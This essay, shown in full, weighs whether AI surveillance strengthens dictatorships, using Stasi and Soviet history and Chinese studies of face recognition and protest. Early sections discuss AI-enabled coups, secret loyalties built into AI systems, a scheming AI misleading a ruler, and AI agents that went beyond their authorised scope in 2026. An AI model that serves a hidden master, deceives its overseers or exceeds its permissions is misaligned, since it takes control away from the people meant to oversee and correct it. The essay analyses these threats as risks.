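Machines do not refuse orders, as soldiers sometimes do when told to fire on a crowd, and they have no personal ties or careers to consider. In Truex's interview, Molly Roberts says that AI might reduce the principal-agent problem in surveillance, which is the difficulty of controlling employees whose aims differ from their employer's. A government that uses people for surveillance has to recruit, train and monitor them. Software could do much of the surveillance instead, and as it improves it may do the administrators' work as well.

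Then the number of people the ruler must trust falls further, perhaps to the handful who can give the software instructions or change how it is trained. If there were only one such person, with a 0.1% chance of defecting each year, the chance of a betrayal within ten years would be about 1%, compared with 86% for the 200 administrators. But he could do far more than leak an archive, and if he might be able to take over the state with an instruction, he would also be more tempted to betray it than a clerk who could only leak files.

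Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. They warn that a military or government might deploy AI systems loyal to an individual leader instead of the law. They also describe secret loyalty, in which someone involved in building a system makes it serve him while it appears to serve its official owner. A third danger is that a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems.

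Their main concern is that such a coup could end a democracy, but the argument also applies to a dictator's security chief or to the engineers at his supplier. A dictatorship has fewer courts and independent auditors that might discover a secret loyalty. But the dictator already commands the police and the army, so he is the person best placed to make the AI loyal to himself. The scenario assumes systems considerably more capable than the scoring and face-recognition software that police use now. No such coup has taken place, and there is much less evidence for this argument than the leaks provide for theirs.

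Some rulers would depend on people outside their country. Jennifer Pan points out in the same interview that Beijing could limit Chinese models to domestic use, cutting off foreign governments that use them for surveillance, and that American companies could also withdraw access to theirs. A government that runs a model on its own computers is safer from this than one that rents it over the internet, but it needs its own engineers to keep the model running.

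A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI, and can't easily use people to control it because he is using it to avoid relying on people.

### Software as an unreliable subordinate

Harari uses a similar argument to warn that dictators are more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms. In a dictatorship, a scheming AI might only have to mislead or manipulate one man, who has already weakened everyone able to contradict him.

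Suppose the software flags a president's interior minister as plotting against him. If the president believes a false warning, he arrests a loyal man who may have been the only person able to check the software. If he ignores a true one, he may lose power. Rulers faced the same choice when a human security chief made the accusation, and some chiefs lied. But the president could question the chief, threaten him with prison, or ask a rival agency. Threats don't work on software, and a second program may make the same mistake.

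An ordinary false positive would cause this harm even if the software had no aims of its own. It is harder to say whether the software could also pursue aims that nobody gave it. Roberts's point about the principal-agent problem holds only if the machine's aims match its owner's. The police software in use today mostly scores and matches without pursuing any aims, but AI agents, which are more capable and act on their own, sometimes went beyond their authorised scope in 2026.

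A ruler who hands arrests or border controls to an AI agent needs people who understand it well enough to overrule it or shut it down, and those people could also shut it down when the ruler most needs it.

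## Which human failures automation removes

Rulers who relied on people also had informers who lied, officials who hid bad news, and soldiers who sometimes refused to fire. Automation benefits a dictator only if the failures it removes outweigh the new ones it introduces.

The table lists the main ways in which human surveillance has failed, with examples from East Germany and the Soviet Union.

| What went wrong | Example | What automation does |
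|---|---|---|
| Too few people to read what the police collected | The archive of East Germany's secret police | Removes most of the problem |
| Informers lied | False accusations in Kiev, 1930s | Reduces it |
| Officials hid bad news | Invented cotton harvests in Soviet Uzbekistan | Leaves the motive, but makes some lies harder |
| Enforcers would not shoot | Moscow, August 1991 | Changes little until machines use force |
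| Surveillance cost too much | One secret police officer for every 180 East Germans | Reduces it |
| Leaders chose not to use force | East Germany, 1989 | Leaves it |

### A hundred kilometres of files

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, collected a great deal of information and often acted on it slowly. Common Dreams' *You Know Who Else Collected Metadata?* (2014) describes several Stasi files that a reporter obtained, including one on a man who wrote poems against the government. Three informants reported on him, but officers never opened his letters or listened to his phone calls, and the regime collapsed before they did anything more.

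The Stasi left about 111 kilometres of files. If a metre of shelf holds 10,000 pages, that is 1.1 billion pages, and reading them at a page a minute would take about 10,500 working years. With some 90,000 staff, the Stasi could have read the whole archive once, but not every time an officer had a new question, such as which of a poet's friends had recently asked to travel to Hungary.

The Stasi also tried computers. Its archive contains 106 data projects, according to *About the archives*, a guide from BStU, the German agency that looked after the files. Booß's 2021 history of the Stasi's information processing is titled *Vom Scheitern der kybernetischen Utopie* ("On the failure of the cybernetic utopia").

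Suppose a language model can read a million words for a dollar. At 300 words a page, it could read the whole archive for about $330,000, and reread it the next week to answer a different question. If it passed one page in 100 to human readers, 105 people could read those pages in a year.

This is the clearest gain from automation, and it is greatest when police are investigating someone they already suspect. A search for unknown enemies would still turn up mostly harmless people.

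### Lies from below

In the 1930s a Kiev party member named Nikolaenko accused so many colleagues of disloyalty that the local party expelled her. In March 1937 Stalin praised her in a speech as an ordinary person who had seen what her superiors missed, which made her accusations far more dangerous. Nikita Khrushchev, who took charge of Ukraine the following year, wrote in his memoirs that he came to think she was mad.

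Police with phone records can check some accusations from informers. If an informer claims that Wen, the unpaid bus mechanic, met a foreign journalist on Thursday, the records may show that their phones were 20 kilometres apart. The records can't show whether Wen insulted the party leader over lunch. Automation therefore reduces the damage from lying informers, but only when the alleged act would have left a record.

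Automation could prevent some of the lies officials tell their superiors. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Soviet Uzbekistan reported hundreds of thousands of tonnes of cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it. Satellites could now measure the fields, but they can't measure whether the people working in them are content, and officials with careers to protect still have a reason to lie about that.

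Officials also supply much of the data and choose the settings. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent from a police academy in Fujian province for software that detects "potential mass incidents", the official term for protests and other unrest. The software uses sound sensors, cameras and official reports to flag an incident as it starts. If it misses one, it reviews the recordings to improve.

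Cameras make it harder for a local official to hide a large protest in a square, but he can still leave workers' complaints out of his reports or make the software less sensitive before an inspection. The software can learn from an incident it missed only if somebody records the incident, and the official may have reasons not to record it.

### Orders that nobody carries out

On the night of 20 August 1991, the leaders of a coup against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a KGB special unit called Alpha to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed the next day.

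Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that AI could free dictators from this danger. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in a passage quoted by Truex, he writes that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He argues that AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he worries most about China, which he considers the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI.

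Amodei is right that software can choose victims without pity, as when a program lists people for phoning relatives abroad. Software can also weaken the reluctance of the people who use it, as it did in Xinjiang.

People still have to make the arrests. If soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, a better list of the people in it doesn't help the ruler at that moment. He would need machines that use force without a crew, such as the armed drones that Amodei fears. No government is known to police its own cities with them.

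Human reluctance has also limited repression less than Amodei suggests. People carried out the Soviet arrest quotas of 1937 and the detentions in Xinjiang. Iran's government found enough men to fire on crowds in January 2026. Refusals like Alpha's are rare, but a single refusal can decide who holds power. Reliable armed machines would therefore help a ruler a great deal, but today's software gives him little protection against a mutiny.

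### Paying for police

Katja Hoyer wrote in the Spectator that the Stasi at its peak had one officer for every 180 East Germans, while the Gestapo had about one for every 10,000 citizens. At the Stasi's ratio, China would need about 7.8 million secret police officers. The Stasi also recruited hundreds of thousands of informants.

Cameras and phone records can do some of this work more cheaply. Weber (2025) argues in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that AI can reduce the Communist Party's reliance on human police officers. Part of the saving disappears if officers have to check many false alarms. High costs threaten a regime's survival less than the other failures in the table. East Germany had heavy debts, but it could still pay the Stasi when the government fell.

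### What Honecker already knew

A Stasi survey finished in May 1989 listed 160 opposition groups across East Germany, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents. Officers had watched the groups closely, planted informers in them and tried to intimidate their members. But the Stasi couldn't break up the groups and jail the activists without permission from the party leader, Erich Honecker. He hesitated because he feared for his country's reputation in the West.

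Better software might have found a few more groups, but Honecker already knew enough to order arrests. Automation doesn't make this kind of decision for a leader. At most, it lets him face it less often, if police can stop gatherings while they are still small.

### Does police software reduce protest?

The best evidence that AI helps a regime concerns small gatherings. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether face recognition reduces unrest in China. The censorship study by Cao, Li and Yue has the same title. Beraja and his colleagues took 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 from a database that software compiles from news reports. They also searched nearly three million government purchase records and found 28,023 contracts between security agencies and face-recognition companies.

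Police tended to buy more face recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is hard to tell whether the software works, because places with a lot of unrest buy a lot of it, and a simple comparison could make it look like the cause of the unrest. The economists avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects protests but which the police can't control. A statistical program found the combinations of thunder, rain, visibility and other conditions that predicted local unrest, especially on days with unrest elsewhere in China. The economists then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more police face recognition.

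Having a stock of police software one standard deviation larger reduced the effect of the weather on the number of incidents by about a quarter. If favourable weather would otherwise bring four extra incidents, a prefecture with the larger stock would have three extra. When police had bought more high-resolution cameras as well as more software, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect.

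The economists also looked for other explanations. Face recognition bought by bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools did not clearly reduce unrest, so the result probably isn't just a sign of modern or well-run local government. Past unrest also did not change the effect of the weather.

Companies that won police contracts after local unrest released about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary customers. Repression therefore helped pay for better tools, an advantage informer networks never had.

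The economists estimated a reduction of a quarter, but the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about a half. Although the weather was outside anyone's control, prefectures chose how much software to buy, and those that bought more may also have repressed people in ways the economists didn't measure. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as a threat to organise a boycott, though the results were similar for each type. The economists say their findings don't mean China's stability rests mainly on AI.

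The study's main limit for a comparison with human failures is that it measures local unrest and excludes nationwide incidents. Software that prevented a quarter of local incidents for seven years and then missed a nationwide uprising would look like a success in these data.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026) also suggests that face recognition matters more than cameras alone. It used image-recognition software to map surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street photographs from China, and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. Cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests seem to have moved a few streets away. This is weaker evidence than the weather comparison, because cities that buy face recognition may differ in other ways.

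Other evidence suggests the benefit may not last. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, used two Chinese pilot projects that coincided with national surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant, but the effect faded as they got used to it and reconsidered the risk of breaking rules. PRIO points out that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded more protests even as digital control has deepened.

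A rise in protests doesn't contradict the weather study. If disputes over unpaid wages and demolished homes double, and software prevents a quarter of the resulting protests, there are still 50% more protests than before. But the rise does show that these tools fall well short of ending protest.

### Small errors and large ones

Human failures tend to be frequent, small and visible, while several automated failures are rare, large and hidden until a crisis. The next table shows how far this holds for the main failures of both kinds.

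| Failure | How often | How much it affects | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| An informer lies | Constantly | One person or family | The victim, and perhaps the neighbours |
| Officials invent figures | Constantly | A province | Local people at once, the capital years later |
| Enforcers refuse orders | Rarely | Sometimes the whole regime | Everybody |
| Software raises false alarms | Daily | Up to thousands of people | The people flagged |
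| People evade the software | Daily | Usually a single person or gathering | Often nobody |
| Offices with shared software miss the same threat | Rarely | Every office that uses it | Nobody, until the threat appears |
| Censorship software meets opinions that people used to hide | In a crisis | Possibly most critical posts | Censors, after the posts have spread |
| A checkpoint app crashes | Occasionally | A city | Everybody |
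| Someone copies the central archive | Rarely | Potentially every file | Perhaps nobody, until a leak |

The generalisation fits shared software, starved censorship filters and central archives best. It doesn't fit false alarms and evasion, which happen every day, or crashes, which are very public. Human failures can also be hidden from the ruler. Neighbours may know that an informer is lying when the ruler doesn't. Farm workers knew that the Uzbek cotton didn't exist, but Moscow paid for it for years.

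A regime can survive frequent small errors more easily because they rarely happen together. One informer may invent a conspiracy while another misses a real one, and an officer who reads both reports may notice that something is wrong. In the example of 100 police districts, separate systems failed more often than a shared one but almost never failed together. Human systems have this advantage only when people fail independently, which they did not do in 1989.

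### How obedience collapsed

In August 1989 thousands of East Germans fled to the West through Hungary. The unrest this caused persuaded many opposition activists that it was time to speak out, according to Stasi-Mediathek. On 9 and 10 September they founded New Forum, which soon became the best known of their groups. A month later about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. Honecker lost power on 18 October, and the border opened on 9 November.

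The regime's weakness stayed hidden until a crisis and then affected everything at once, like a fault in shared software. The failures spread because people reacted to each other, as Kuran described among citizens. The same applies to officers, because each one who held back made it easier for others to hold back.

A simple version of the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose a commander orders 100 officers to clear a square. One will refuse whatever the others do, a second will refuse once he has seen one refusal, a third once he has seen two, and so on through the hundredth. All 100 end up refusing. But if the second officer waits for two refusals instead of one, only the first refuses. The commander can't tell the two forces apart beforehand, because both normally obey him.

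If a machine that always obeys replaces the 50th officer, the first 49 still refuse, but the next officer won't refuse until he sees 50 refusals, so the mutiny stops halfway. This is the best case for Amodei's argument, because a few obedient machines in the right places could prevent a general collapse. Real officers aren't so evenly spread in how many refusals they wait for, and the machine must be able to do an officer's job in the square, which today's police software can't.

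Automating the police also doesn't stop citizens from reacting to one another. Censorship can slow these reactions, but people can still see a crowd in the street. Weber argues that the party's lasting weakness is that a vast population is unpredictable, especially when officials blunder and cause hardship.

The events of 1989 therefore show that the generalisation holds only for routine errors. Where a regime depends on people's loyalty, human systems can fail as suddenly and completely as any shared program. Automation would reduce that danger only if it replaced people who might disobey, but today's police tools mainly replace people who watch and read.

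### Keeping both people and machines

A regime can add surveillance software and keep its informers. According to PRIO, the Communist Party's control still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations that have long been part of everyday life. Pei's estimate of 10 to 15 million informants also suggests continued reliance on people.

Whether a mixed system is safer depends on how its parts work together. Suppose software detects 70% of the strikes that workers are planning and informers detect 50%, and that their mistakes are independent. If police investigate whenever either source raises an alarm, they miss only 15% of strikes. If they act only when both agree, they miss 65%. If they only ask informers for more detail about people the software has already flagged, they miss 30%, the same as when using the software alone.

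The first arrangement also produces the most false alarms, so a ruler might use it only for quiet enquiries and require informers and software to agree before an arrest. This only works if officers take informers seriously when they contradict the software, which many officials in Xinjiang didn't dare to do.

A mixed system may also lose its human side over time. The face-recognition study found that Chinese police forces hired significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought the software, and that a larger share of the new officers worked at desks instead of on patrol. The study didn't count informants, and a fall in hiring doesn't show that the remaining officers know less, but fewer patrol officers probably means fewer people who know Wen's street.

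### Who gains and who takes the risk

PRIO argues that countries becoming more authoritarian have the most to gain from AI surveillance. China built its networks of officials and informants over decades and later added software to them. A government without those networks can now buy cameras, face recognition and a control room from a foreign supplier.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by the four economists who studied unrest in China, used trade records to show that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after domestic unrest. These imports coincided with a wider decline in the quality of their institutions. In the Taipei Times (2024), the economists cautioned that the imports may not have caused the decline, since a government seeking more control might import surveillance AI and weaken institutions at the same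 time. They also found suggestive evidence that autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies.

A newly authoritarian government can gain a lot from modest software. To follow 300 journalists, lawyers and opposition organisers around the clock, with three shifts of four officers per target, it would need 3,600 officers, whom it may not have. With cameras and phone records, a few dozen analysts could follow most of the targets' movements. The government already knows these people's names and faces, so it avoids most of the false alarms that come from scanning everybody.

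The same government takes on the most risk if it later becomes a full police state without also building a network of people. It would have no neighbourhood committees to explain an odd signal and few informers to tell it what frightened citizens really think. If it had also bought everything from one foreign company, a single fault or a dispute with the supplier could affect every district. Only soldiers would be left to control a crowd, and their loyalty would matter as much as it did in Moscow in 1991.

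China has less to gain from each new tool because it already watched its population closely. It also takes less risk while it keeps paying for informants and local police. But a government's survival can still depend on enough armed men obeying it, as Iran's did in January 2026.
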